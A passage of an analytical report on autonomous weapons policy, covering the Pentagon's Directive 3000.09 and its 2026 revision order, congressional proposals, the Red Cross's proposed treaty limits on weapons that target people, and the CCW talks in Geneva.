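The directive defines "minimize" much more leniently, as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still meeting the mission's objectives. It adds that this does not mean removing risk by never engaging, which is reasonable because a weapon that never fires is useless. But the directive gives no figure for an acceptable level, whereas the Pentagon's fuze standard allows one premature arming in a million before launch. Directive 3000.09 instead has the under secretary for research and engineering oversee the setting of minimum thresholds for autonomy.

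The directive requires safeguards and cybersecurity in proportion to the harm that a mistaken strike or an intruder's tampering could cause. The data on an American munition should therefore be hard to read, unlike the data on the unencrypted Russian drone in Zaporizhzhia. That would make it harder for an enemy to learn the munition's target profile and build decoys, but it would also hinder outside investigators. The directive requires the technology to be auditable, but only by "relevant personnel".

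Operators must have clear procedures to activate and deactivate the weapon's functions, and feedback on its status. The department's ethical principles for AI, which the directive incorporates, also call for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. Neither passage requires that deactivation still work under jamming. An independent onboard device like NASA's Safeguard could end a flight without a communications link, but the directive does not require one.

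### Who has to approve

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding.

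At the first review, the officials check that the design allows for human judgement, stays within limits on time and area, accounts for risks to non-targets and minimises failures. They also require test plans and a preliminary legal review. By the second review, the programme must have demonstrated its training and controls, tested the weapon under realistic conditions and completed the legal review. It must also have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour.

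An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environment, targets or expected countermeasures change so much that it falls outside the earlier approval. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for "urgent military need". The design requirements still apply under a waiver, but the reviewing officials don't check that the weapon meets them.

Four categories skip the senior review altogether:

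- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or vehicles and ships with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks by engaging materiel targets;
- operator-supervised weapons that engage materiel targets to defend deployed uncrewed vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that apply only non-lethal, non-kinetic force to materiel targets.

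The exemptions from senior review for autonomous weapons apply only to materiel targets, so none covers weapons that select people as targets. The exemption for semi-autonomous weapons has no such limit, so a Switchblade 300 with a fragmentation warhead needs no senior review as long as an operator picks each target. Harpy would need review even though it attacks only radars, because it searches for them without human supervision.

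Whether a weapon needs the senior review depends on how it is "intended" to operate. Just Security gives the example of the Altius, a drone that its American maker, Anduril, has marketed as able to carry out a whole mission with an operator supervising. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still had to make the final call. The Altius needs the review if supervised attack remains an intended mode, however its crews usually operate it, but not if the Army buys it without that mode.

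The public cannot check how officials have settled such cases. In DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson declined to discuss the review of any particular weapon. According to Just Security, there are no known reports that the United States has fielded an offensive, fully autonomous weapon, and no known official statement that it has not.

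### The lost-communications clause of 2012

The 2012 edition barred semi-autonomous weapons from selecting new targets if they lost communications. The weapons could still finish an attack on a target that an operator had already selected, as Ukraine's guidance modules do.

The 2023 edition has no such clause. It mentions lost communications only in its definition of failure, which lists "communications degradation" and "jamming" as causes. The 2012 edition also listed communications degradation as a cause, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, so the revision kept the general entry and dropped the specific rule. Breaking Defense (2023) found that the text had grown from 15 pages to 24, with a new flowchart and working group but no major new limits. It also quoted Horowitz, who called the revision "not a major policy change".

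He was largely right about a munition designed to search once its link fails. Such a munition has an autonomous mode, so it falls outside the semi-autonomous exemption and needs both approvals. The old clause was never a complete ban, because even in 2012 a designer could seek senior approval for such a munition as an autonomous weapon.

The change matters more for munitions that select a new target by mistake. Suppose an operator selects a truck, the link fails, smoke hides the truck and the tracker locks on to a bus. Under the 2012 clause, a reviewer only had to check whether the weapon had engaged something that no operator had selected, and here it had. Under the 2023 text, the weapon is still semi-autonomous, since nobody intended it to attack the bus. The reviewer has to decide whether such failures are rare enough to be acceptable, and the directive does not define an acceptable rate.

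### An anti-personnel munition under the directive

Suppose a company offers the US Army a 2 kg loitering munition with a fragmentation warhead, 20 minutes of flight time and software that recognises human figures. If an operator selects each person it attacks, the munition is semi-autonomous and does not need the senior review, even if it can finish an approved dive without a link. If it searches a square kilometre and attacks any human figure it finds, it needs approval twice. It would still need both approvals if a supervisor had a working link and an abort button, because the targets are people.

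The company would prefer its search mode to count as semi-autonomous, and it might argue that the operator has selected a specific target group. Just Security says the directive's examples, such as "a particular formation of enemy tanks", could suggest that a category like "any hostile soldier" is too broad. The glossary explicitly states that a general class or a specific type of target does not qualify.

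A target group can also disperse before the weapon reaches it. A Just Security article describes a hypothetical drone swarm launched at a tank formation that reconnaissance spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered, and the directive does not settle whether the drones may hunt them individually. In 20 minutes at 30 km/h, each tank could have moved up to 10 km, putting it anywhere in an area of about 314 square km.

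People are harder still. An operator may select six soldiers at a treeline, and an officer can reasonably call them a group, but software that recognises only human figures cannot tell them from anyone else after it loses sight of them. After five minutes at walking pace, they could be anywhere within an area of about half a square kilometre.

The company could also argue that its munition is semi-autonomous. The directive puts homing munitions that lock on after launch in that category if crews use procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the selected targets are in the seeker's view when it switches on. If five civilians per square km are scattered at random, the chance that at least one is inside a search area of 0.01 square km is about 5%. In the company's full square km, it is over 99%. The argument is reasonable for the small area and hopeless for the large one, but the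 directive sets no minimum probability, so somebody has to decide how large an area is too large.

If the department treats the search mode as autonomous, the munition goes through these steps.

| Step | What the directive requires | Kind of control |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Room for human judgement, limits of time and area that fit the commander's intent, and a way to deactivate functions | Requirement without figures |
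| Legal review | Lawyers assess the weapon against domestic and international law | Review |
| Before formal development | Three senior officials approve | Review, which the deputy secretary can waive |
| Testing | Realistic trials against an enemy who adapts | Requirement without a minimum number of trials |
| Before fielding | Three senior officials approve | Review, which the deputy secretary can waive |
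| Use | Commanders may not use or modify a weapon to act autonomously beyond the exemptions without specific approval | Prohibition until officials approve |
| Selecting people as targets | Nothing beyond the steps above and the law of war | No prohibition |

The rule on use is the strictest part of the table. It bars a unit from responding to enemy jamming by switching a munition approved for operator-selected targets into search mode, but the same officials can lift the restriction. The directive is not an American ban on weapons that hunt people. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that it "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

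### The order to rewrite it

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which tells the national security agencies to adopt AI faster. It gave the defence secretary, whom the administration calls the "Secretary of War", 90 days (until 3 September) to update Directive 3000.09, and it requires a yearly review of the directive.

The update has to be consistent with the memorandum's general policies, though the memorandum does not supply new wording. Agencies must eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", test AI systems rigorously and keep them controllable. The memorandum defines controllable as being able to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action as needed. A munition that searches without a link would fail that definition if the Pentagon applied it to each flight. If the Pentagon instead applied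 it to a whole programme, the weapon could count as controllable because engineers could correct its software after a bad strike.

The phrase "human judgment" does not appear in the memorandum. A passage on accountability makes commanders answerable for free speech, privacy and civil liberties, but does not mention strikes on the wrong target.

Another passage requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend. The concern is probably suppliers who could switch off their software. Taken literally, the requirement also counts against any munition that ends its flight when it loses its link, because an enemy could disable it by jamming.

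The order followed a dispute with the AI company Anthropic, which had refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon rejected the company's limits on 27 February and took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against it. Human Rights Watch's *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) describes the decision as a clear sign that the Pentagon is unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards, although the Pentagon could reject a supplier's limits and still keep its own.

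Senator Ruben Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, sent Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth six questions on 12 June and requested answers within two weeks. He asked how the revised directive would prevent friendly fire and protect civilians in countries that host American forces, and how the department would balance speed against the risk that an enemy manipulates the weapons. He also asked whether allies had been told about autonomous weapons on or crossing their territory, and whether the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which develops such systems, had any staff dedicated to civilian harm. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* notes that the department has disclosed little about how it applies the directive.

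No revised directive appears to have become public by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The update may be late, or the Pentagon may have issued it without an announcement. The memorandum also ordered a classified annex within the same 90 days, but that annex is part of the memorandum, so it is not evidence that the new directive is secret. The Pentagon cleared the directive's 2023 edition for public release. Until the new text is public, nobody outside the government can say what it changes or whether it restores the lost-communications clause.

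Meanwhile, the department is moving ahead with its plans to field autonomous weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports on a 30 November memo about a new headquarters for the military's drone programmes. The Pentagon plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027 and to have the command operating at a basic level by 1 October 2027. According to the memo, the secretary can delegate existing authorities if Congress does not legislate.

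### What Congress has proposed

The Senate Armed Services Committee included its own rules for autonomous weapons in its draft of the annual defence bill, which it finished on 10 June. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), the rules largely follow a bill that Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed had introduced two days earlier, and the Republican majority accepted them. The draft endorses the Pentagon's embrace of these weapons and urges the department to "maximize uses" of the technology.

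The draft would write the directive's review process into law, so a new edition could not simply delete it. It would also make weapons:

- allow supervision by human operators;
- include methods for intervention or termination;
- include fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control;
- give controllers adequate monitoring data;
- keep records of the data and logic used to select targets.

Read literally, these requirements are much stricter than the directive. No operator could take manual control of Harpy, or of a munition that keeps searching after its link fails. A timer would not let a person take control, although the Pentagon might argue that it is a method of termination. The provision on records would preserve some of the evidence that was missing in Libya, but only if the munition transmits its record before it explodes.

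The draft would also create a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could eventually provide the error rates that the public debate lacks, if the Pentagon published them. The draft would bar autonomous systems and AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but it does not adopt Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from choosing the targets of nuclear weapons. Senators Adam Schiff and Elissa Slotkin also had bills, and the committee adopted substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam.

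Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning* reports that the House Armed Services Committee's version would instead direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning. The policy would then cover software that draws up a list of targets, even if a person flew every munition. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank, called this a "big change".

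Marcia Smith's *HASC Releases Final FY2027 NDAA* (2026) reported that the final bill came out on 8 December. Claire Carter's *What's in the $1.15 trillion National Defense Authorization Act?* (2026) notes that the bill meets the president's defence spending request but leaves out a further $350 billion that the White House had sought. The text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), still had a blank for the bill number, so the House had yet to vote on it. Its contents list includes standards for autonomous systems that shoot down small drones, a defensive use for which the directive's rules are already lenient.

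Negotiators often drop or rewrite provisions, so the committees' June drafts are not evidence of what the final bill requires. A provision in either draft binds the Pentagon only if it is in the text that both chambers pass and the president signs.

### Whether looser rules would help

The most practical argument for loosening the directive is that its reviews could delay updates. In Ukraine, both sides keep changing their jamming and decoys, and the directive lists a substantial change in expected countermeasures among the reasons for a new review. Suppose engineers update a munition every month and a third of the updates count as substantial. Those four updates a year would each need two approvals, so one weapon would require eight reviews a year. Ten such weapons would require 80, more than one a week, from some of the busiest officials in the Pentagon.

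Officials could avoid much of this review burden by approving a range of future updates at the start, which the directive seems to allow. This would save time, but they would know less about the weapon that soldiers launch. The review also applies only to weapons that select their own targets and are not exempt, so loosening it would not help a Switchblade, which does not need one.

The deterrence argument is that the United States cannot leave these weapons to its rivals. The Congressional Research Service records the view that the United States may have to develop them if competitors do, and NSPM-11 accuses competitors of already using AI with little regard for human oversight. An enemy may also fear American munitions less if it knows they stop when jammed. But the directive lets the Pentagon build weapons that do not stop, so deterrence is a reason to speed up approvals, not to abolish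 them.

Unclear definitions may also lead officers and manufacturers to believe that the directive requires a human in the loop, and so to abandon lawful designs that senior officials would have approved. Just Security calls on the Pentagon to explain how tightly a target group must be bounded and where AI agents that plan operations fit in. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* goes further and argues that software that selects targets and decides when to strike is itself a weapon system. These are good reasons to rewrite the directive, but a clearer version could easily be stricter. Under CSIS's definition, it would cover far more software than it does now.

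### What a mistake would cost

The soldiers who launch a badly tested munition are often the first people it puts at risk. Patriot batteries hit friendly forces in 2003 even though they had trained crews, and a munition searching without a communications link has nobody to correct it. Gallego warns that a weaker review could lead to more friendly fire and more harm to civilians.

Hurried testing is more dangerous when a weapon will be used in large numbers. Suppose a munition attacks the wrong people once in 1,000 flights. A trial of 300 flights has a 74% chance of finding no such mistake. If the Army then launches 10,000 of them, it should expect ten wrong attacks. A weapon meant to be cheap and plentiful therefore needs more testing than a rare one, but the administration's latest budget request would cut the Pentagon's operational testing office by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control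 Association.

American forces also depend on foreign bases and on permission to fly over other countries, and Gallego points out that a government might withdraw either after an autonomous weapon killed its citizens. This gives an enemy a reason to cause such an accident. Using a decoy to lure a munition into a friendly village might do more damage to the United States than shooting the munition down. The risk is plausible, though Gallego gives no example of an ally closing a base after such an accident.

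These dangers are greatest when the weapon selects people, because soldiers, allies and civilians all match a human profile. The Pentagon could reasonably speed up reviews of software updates for munitions that attack only radars or tanks, while keeping both full reviews for any munition that selects people. The design requirements include no numbers, so without those reviews nobody outside the programme would have to judge whether the munition's error rate was acceptable.

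Restoring the 2012 clause on lost communications would be even less of a burden. Semi-autonomous munitions are already supposed to attack only targets an operator has selected, so the clause would slow down only those that cannot reliably keep to these targets when the link fails.

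## The Red Cross proposal: no autonomous attacks on people, and limits on the rest

The ICRC wants a treaty that would rule out any loitering munition that autonomously targets people. Directive 3000.09 allows the Pentagon to field such a weapon if the required officials approve it. The ICRC first put its recommendations to all states on 12 May 2021, according to its *Autonomous weapons*, and its position paper of December 2025 gives the full legal argument.

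The treaty would ban anti-personnel autonomous weapons. It would also ban unpredictable ones, meaning those whose users cannot understand, predict and explain how they work and what they will do. Other autonomous weapons would remain legal within these limits:

- they may attack only military objectives by nature;
- they may operate only for a limited time and over a limited area;
- they may make only a limited number of strikes;
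- armies may use them only where no civilians or civilian objects are present;
- a person must be able to supervise them, intervene in time and switch them off, as far as this is feasible, and where it is not, the weapon must destroy or neutralise itself.

The ICRC gives no figures, so states would have to negotiate how many minutes or square kilometres to allow, or leave that to commanders. The condition about civilians is the strictest. Read literally, it excludes any area containing even an empty farmhouse, because a farmhouse is a civilian object. The cap on strikes hardly affects a single loitering munition, which can strike only once, but it would matter for a swarm.

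The ban on unpredictable weapons is harder to apply. The ICRC is most concerned about software that keeps learning after launch and about swarms, which may behave in ways nobody programmed. A munition whose recognition software stops learning before launch is a less clear case. Engineers can test how often it mistakes a bus for a tank, but they may be unable to explain any particular mistake. If the treaty requires such explanations, it could ban most image recognition based on machine learning, even for attacks on tanks, but much of that software could pass if a measured error rate is enough. An expert quoted by Defense One (2021) expected the debate to turn to what counts as unpredictable.

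The ICRC doubts that probabilities give a commander enough information about complex swarms. Requiring more than probabilities for all autonomous weapons would be too strict, because no such weapon can meet that requirement. The formulas that engineers developed for weapons like LOCAAS, for example, also give only probabilities.

### Judging every strike before launch

The legal rules on attacks bind people, so those who plan, order or carry out an attack must decide whether it is lawful and cannot hand that decision to software. Once someone activates an autonomous weapon, no person helps choose its target, so the user must decide before activation. The ICRC therefore wants users to judge every possible strike in advance, allowing for foreseeable changes, and wants tight limits on the area, the period and the range of targets.

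A simple model shows how quickly the task grows. Suppose people are scattered at random with density ρ and walk in random directions at speed *v*. The number who are in an area *A* with perimeter *P* at launch, or who enter it during the next *t* hours, is on average

*N* = ρ(*A* + *vPt*/π)

The totals below are for square search areas with five people per square km walking at 5 km/h. Someone who leaves and comes back counts twice.

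| Search area | At launch | After 10 minutes | After 1 hour | After 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 km² | 5 | 10 | 37 | 196 |
| 10 km² | 50 | 67 | 151 | 654 |

Of the 37 people who are in the smaller area at some point during an hour, the user could have seen only five before launch. Even if a square km is empty at launch, about five people will walk in within ten minutes if the density outside is the same. Real civilians follow roads and avoid gunfire, so the figures are only illustrative, but they show why a limit on area does little without a limit on time.

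The argument depends on the ICRC's view that an attack begins at activation, which seems right because no human is involved afterwards. The ICRC's demand that all possible strikes be lawful is more doubtful, since no artillery commander could guarantee that. Elsewhere in the paper, the ICRC asks only for a "reasonable degree of certainty" about the weapon's effects. That standard is workable, but under it the argument shows only that limits are necessary, not how strict they must be.

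Proportionality raises a further problem, because the user must weigh civilian harm against the military advantage of a strike on an unknown target. The ICRC allows an army that launches loitering munitions at several radars, as part of one attack on an air-defence system, to judge the advantage of each strike in light of the whole attack. Harpy's users could rely on this, but an army that sends munitions out to hit whatever targets they find would have to justify each strike separately.

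On the ICRC's reading, using an autonomous weapon does not in itself excuse an army for failing to cancel a mistaken attack, even if giving up its link to the weapon made cancelling infeasible. If the army could feasibly have used another weapon that let a person intervene, the rule on precautions may have required it to do so. A self-destruct device or a timer may be one of the precautions, but it does not fulfil the duty to cancel a mistaken attack.

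### Why people are the hardest case

A person's legal status depends on what they are doing and why. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian who steals weapons from a military base. The theft could look the same to a camera whatever his motive, but the law protects him from attack if he wants to sell the weapons for personal gain. If he is taking them to help the enemy, he is participating in the hostilities and loses that protection for as long as he does so.

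Surrender is just as hard to recognise. A soldier laying down a rifle before raising his hands may move much like one about to shoulder it and fire. States don't even agree on what a white flag means. France and Belgium treat it as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. Wounded soldiers may lie unconscious or wave incoherently in pain, and one crawling towards the enemy for help could appear to be advancing.

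Emptying the area of civilians does not solve this problem. Suppose 100 enemy soldiers are in a search area and ten of them lie wounded in the open. The other 90 take cover and show themselves only a tenth of the time, so on average a munition can see nine of them and all ten wounded. If it attacks one of these 19 people at random, it has a 53% chance of hitting someone the law protects, although only a tenth of the soldiers are wounded. A better camera would find more of the hidden soldiers, but the munition could still attack the wounded unless it could recognise them.

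Large-scale use of munitions that cannot recognise surrender or injury could violate another old rule, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. The ICRC sees that danger particularly in swarms, because many such munitions would keep striking people who were already out of the fight.

### Objects that are military by nature

A tank's status is much more stable. It is a military objective when the munition takes off and almost certainly still one when the munition arrives. The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) contrasts the tank with a civilian bus that carries troops for a while and then returns to carrying passengers.

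Military objects also tend to look or sound distinctive. The ICRC points out that a merchant ship is unlikely to trigger a weapon set to detect the signature of an enemy submarine.

The category can include vehicles that should not be attacked. Some armies use armoured personnel carriers as ambulances, which are legally protected, but a profile based on hull shape would match both the ambulances and the troop carriers. Russia and Ukraine both use T-72 tanks, so a munition programmed to attack T-72s might hit its own side. The restriction reduces unlawful strikes but does not ensure that every match is a lawful target, which is one reason the ICRC also wants the other limits.

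The Red Cross proposal would greatly affect weapons already in use or being tested. Autonomous weapons could still attack radars and tanks, but not ordinary trucks or a propane tank at a petrol station.

### The wording of August 2026

By August 2026, the text that governments were discussing in Geneva lacked two paragraphs that the ICRC asked them to add. The first, on anti-personnel weapons, would prohibit the development and use of autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons" or with a target profile that "otherwise represents one or more persons". The second would restrict use to "military objectives by nature". The ICRC still thought the draft was a sufficient basis for starting negotiations without them. The ICRC (2026) reported that the November review conference failed to agree on a clear mandate to negotiate.

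The wording about presence, proximity and contact comes from the ban on anti-personnel mines. The clause on target profiles adapts it to weapons that compare what they sense with a stored pattern. The clause would plainly cover software that recognises human figures or faces, and probably also a munition that homes in on a mobile phone, because the phone stands for the person carrying it.

The ban applies to weapons "designed or used" in this way, so an army could not avoid it by turning an anti-tank munition on infantry. But it is narrower than the version in the ICRC's March 2024 *Submission on autonomous weapon systems to the United Nations Secretary-General*, which would also have prohibited producing, acquiring, stockpiling and transferring these weapons. Under the 2026 paragraph alone, a state could buy anti-personnel autonomous munitions abroad and store them for the next war, so a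 treaty would need the longer list of prohibitions.

### A vehicle with people inside

Suppose a munition recognises tanks by their shape and engine heat. It attacks because a tank is there, whether or not anyone is inside, so the ban does not apply. A tank is also military by nature. The strike is permissible if the army respects the other limits, even though it will probably kill the crew.

The ban thus depends on what triggers the weapon, regardless of who dies. The ICRC (2021) acknowledged that attacks on inhabited vehicles, aircraft and buildings could also raise ethical concerns. There is still a good practical reason for the distinction, because a user can reliably infer something about a target from the fact that it is a tank, but very little from a human outline. A crew can also get out of a tank and run, whereas soldiers cannot change the human shape that triggers the weapon.

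Small changes in design would alter the answer. If engineers made the munition check for a crew's body heat, to avoid wasting it on wrecks, a person's presence would become part of the trigger and the ban would apply. A motorcycle is also an awkward case, because its outline normally includes a rider. The ban might or might not cover that profile, but the second paragraph would rule it out anyway, because a motorcycle is not military by nature.

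Neither paragraph protects a tank crew that is trying to surrender. If the crew is climbing out of the hatches, the munition still detects a tank. Only a supervisor with a working link can call off the strike, so the ICRC's requirement for supervision matters even for the easiest targets.

### An operator who approves each strike

A munition might carry a fragmentation warhead and use software to highlight people on a screen, but attack only when an operator approves a particular person as the target. The proposal does not restrict this munition, because a human intervenes between activation and strike, so it is not an autonomous weapon. Under the proposal, an army could keep using the Switchblade 300 against infantry.

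That result is sound only if the person approving actually considers the decision, and the ICRC shares Bode and Watts's worry that people under pressure may rubber-stamp a machine's suggestions. The World Economic Forum's *Banning autonomous weapons is not the answer* (2018) argues against focusing on autonomy at all, because a system that gives operators too much information and too little time may be impossible to control even with a human crew.

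In 2024 the ICRC partly addressed this by excluding from its definition of human intervention any action that does not "materially affect" how the weapon selects or engages targets. Read narrowly, that definition still counts any required button press, because the weapon cannot strike without it. A better reading would count an approval only if the operator's judgement sometimes changes the outcome. An army could test this by showing an operator 200 recorded targets, including 20 people the law protects. An operator who rejects 18 of those 20 is a substantial check on the software, while one who approves all 200 is letting the software choose the targets. The definition in the December 2025 paper omits the sentence about material effect, and a treaty should restore it.

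If the tracker jumps from the approved person to the nearest human figure, the munition has selected the new target using a general human profile. The ban should then apply, provided the munition was designed or used to work this way. If the tracker switched targets because of an unintended fault, it is unclear from the wording whether the ban applies.

A munition with an unused search mode is a clearer case. If the manufacturer designed that mode to find and attack people, the weapon would be illegal under the ICRC's wording, even if its owner promised never to use the mode. Bode and Watts worry that armies will eventually use such latent abilities to gain an advantage in battle.

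### Bode and Watts's recommendations

Bode and Watts studied existing loitering munitions and reached conclusions similar to the Red Cross's, and they acknowledge the overlap. They differ from the Red Cross mainly on the use of machine learning and on weapons that keep an operator.

| Issue | ICRC | Bode and Watts |
|---|---|---|
| Human approval of each strike | Not required if the weapon attacks only objects and respects the limits | Keep and strengthen direct, real-time assessment of specific targets |
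| Attacks on people | Ban autonomous weapons that target them | The same |
| Objects | Only military objectives by nature | The same |
| Machine learning | Ban it where users cannot understand, predict and explain the effects | Ban it from loitering munitions' targeting functions |
| Civilians | Use only where they and their property are absent | No autonomous use in populated areas |
| Time and area | Limit both | Limit both |
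| Loss of supervision | Self-destruction or self-neutralisation | No specific rule |
| Openness | Not among the treaty limits | Publish details of human control and operators' training |

Bode and Watts' first recommendation is the most demanding. It would end the use of Harpy if it applied to every loitering munition, whereas the ICRC's limits might still permit Harpy over a sea or desert without civilians. But Bode and Watts' rule against autonomous use in populated areas implies that some autonomous use elsewhere would be acceptable. Their recommendations are easier to reconcile if human assessment is the normal standard and the limits on time and area apply to exceptions.

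Their call for openness fills a gap in the ICRC's proposal. A state could accept every limit in the treaty without publishing anything that lets others check how its operators approve strikes.

Other organisations think a ban on targeting people is not enough by itself. Article 36's *Targeting people* (2019) supports such a ban but stresses that it would leave many of the dangers of autonomous weapons in place. Human Rights Watch (2016) argued for banning all fully autonomous weapons, which would include those that attack only tanks. That would protect more people, but armies would find it harder to accept because they would also lose weapons whose targets are much easier to identify.

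### Whether existing law is enough

Critics of a new treaty can use the ICRC's own argument against it. Using a weapon against people is often illegal already if it cannot distinguish a wounded soldier from a fighting one, and if it can tell them apart, a ban would forbid a lawful attack. The ICRC also accepts that a rigorous legal review of new weapons should lead to many of its proposed limits without a treaty.

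The Red Cross replies that states do not agree on what existing law requires. A government that thinks an attack begins when the munition dives may approve a search that another government considers unlawful from the start. Each state reviews its own weapons, so such disagreements can last for years without anyone having to resolve them. A treaty would set a common rule before the weapons spread.

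This argument strongly supports the limits on area, time and supervision, but it is less complete as a case for an absolute ban on anti-personnel weapons. The ICRC finds it "difficult to envisage realistic combat situations" without a significant risk of violations, but it does not say there are none. Suppose a reconnaissance drone has observed four soldiers firing from an isolated trench, and an army sends a munition that may attack armed figures within 20 metres of that spot for the next 30 seconds. A commander might reasonably foresee every possible strike, yet the ban would still prohibit the attack.

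The ICRC defends a complete ban by comparison with other anti-personnel weapons, especially landmines, which armies could use lawfully in theory but overwhelmingly do not in practice. The comparison is imperfect because much of the harm from mines comes from their lasting for years, but it does apply to the problem of allowing exceptions. An army allowed to use a munition to search a trench for 30 seconds could use the same munition to search a town for 20 minutes, and a commander under attack has a strong reason to widen the settings. A complete ban is meant to prevent this, although it also rules out a few lawful strikes.

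Existing weapons bans set a precedent for giving people more protection than objects. States have banned exploding bullets for use against people, as well as lasers designed to blind them, but related weapons for use against equipment remain legal. The ICRC notes that these bans have not stopped anyone from developing explosive ammunition or lasers for that purpose.

### Whether machines would be more careful than soldiers

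A soldier who fears for his life may shoot at the first movement, whereas a munition can wait for a clearer view. Fatigue and the desire for revenge also do not affect software. If autonomous munitions made fewer mistakes than soldiers do, a ban could lead to more civilian deaths.

Human Rights Watch replies that machines lack the judgement people build up over a lifetime and the innate resistance to killing that most people have. That is true, but a machine might still hit fewer wrong people, and experiments could partly settle whether it does. There appears to be no public trial that compares how humans and machines deal with people who are surrendering or wounded.

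Such a trial should compare the software with a remote operator, because the usual alternative to an autonomous munition is the same munition with an operator. That operator watches from several kilometres away and faces no immediate threat from the person on the screen, and so has much less reason to panic than a rifleman. The ban also lets armies use good software to prevent attacks instead of triggering them. For example, a program that recognised raised hands could block a strike an operator had approved.

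Jamming makes the objection harder to answer, because an army whose operators can't reach the munition may shell the trench instead, and shells also kill wounded men. Software that spared even half of the wounded would be an improvement. The best practical reply is that the army could reserve that software for munitions with a link to an operator, and that cheap autonomous weapons might lead to many more attacks than the shells they replaced. Neither point shows that shelling that particular trench would be better.

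The remaining reply is ethical. Heyns (2017), a legal scholar, separates whether machines can follow the law from whether they should have power over life and death. Even perfect accuracy would settle only the first question. The ICRC holds that killing by machine undermines both the agency of the person using force and the dignity of the person who dies. People who judge weapons only by the harm they do will not find this persuasive. The dignity argument would also rule out autonomous attacks on crewed tanks, which the proposal would limit but not ban, because a tank crew has as much dignity as an infantryman. The case for drawing the line at people therefore relies on the practical difficulty of judging them as well as on dignity.

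### Whether a software update could defeat the ban

The same airframe and camera can be used to find either tanks or people. According to Bode and Watts, AeroVironment's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, has said that the technology for a fully autonomous Switchblade mission "pretty much exists today". An inspector can see what an anti-personnel mine is for by opening it, but may find only a processor and encrypted files inside a loitering munition. States that obeyed the ban might suspect that others could break it with a single software update.

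The ICRC would require a new legal review whenever a software change affects how a weapon selects or engages targets. That would bind armies that wanted to comply, but it would not expose cheating. The ICRC warns that states and armed groups may modify or misuse these weapons, including for policing and terrorism, and treats this as a reason to ban them before the designs spread.

Engineers could make target profiles harder to change by designing the munition to accept only those digitally signed by a national authority, so that a unit at the front could not add people to the list. The authority could still sign a new profile, but there would be a record and an official responsible for the decision. States could also prohibit fragmentation warheads on any munition that can search for targets without approval. An inspector could check this by looking at the warhead, much as the cluster munition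 treaty relies on the weight and number of submunitions instead of promised failure rates. The ban would make these munitions less suitable for attacking people, although an anti-tank warhead could still harm them.

Even with these measures, much would depend on whether armies regarded the weapons as unacceptable. The ICRC thinks bans work best when states agree to them before anyone has fielded the weapon, as they did with blinding lasers. It wrote in December 2025 that armies were using autonomous weapons against objects, not people. Six months later, Alexander Kokhanovskyy described the Ukrainian test in which quadcopters had reportedly killed soldiers about two years earlier. On 3 December 2026, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* still called for a specific ban. If Kokhanovskyy's account is accurate, states adopting that ban would have to persuade soldiers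 to give up a weapon they have already tried, as they did with the mine treaty.

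## The Geneva talks: what became of the limits, 2023 to 2026

Governments agreed in 2013 to hold expert meetings on autonomous weapons under the CCW, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. The convention has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so a single government can block a decision. In 2023 the parties told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" within three years, without settling whether the instrument would be legally binding. Several of the limits the ICRC wants went into the group's drafts in some form, but some were later removed.

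The chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text" that he revised as the talks went on. The document list of the UN's disarmament office (UNODA, 2026) includes versions from 18 December 2025 and 5 June 2026, a draft report circulated on 7 July, a revised draft from 3 September and the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The group adopted the final report in the early hours of 5 September, but it is dated 4 September because the chair had "stopped the clock", a diplomatic fiction that keeps a meeting within its deadline.

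### What happened to each limit

The GGE's 2023 report, in Digital Watch's summary, called for limits on the types of target and on the duration and scope of operations. The December 2025 version, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), was much more detailed. (LAWS is the CCW's abbreviation for lethal autonomous weapons systems.) It listed five measures that states "should" take to keep human judgement and control over these weapons:

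- keep them under a responsible chain of command;
- make their effects predictable and controllable, including by limiting types of target, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements;
- prevent them from significantly changing their own mission parameters without a human;
- make sure that people can deactivate them in time "and/or" that they can destroy, deactivate or neutralise themselves;
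- limit them to a defined perimeter and to "military objects".

The text sets no figure for any of these measures. It adds only that those responsible must be able to anticipate and control the effects "adequately", which leaves commanders about as much discretion as the time and area clause in the Pentagon's directive.

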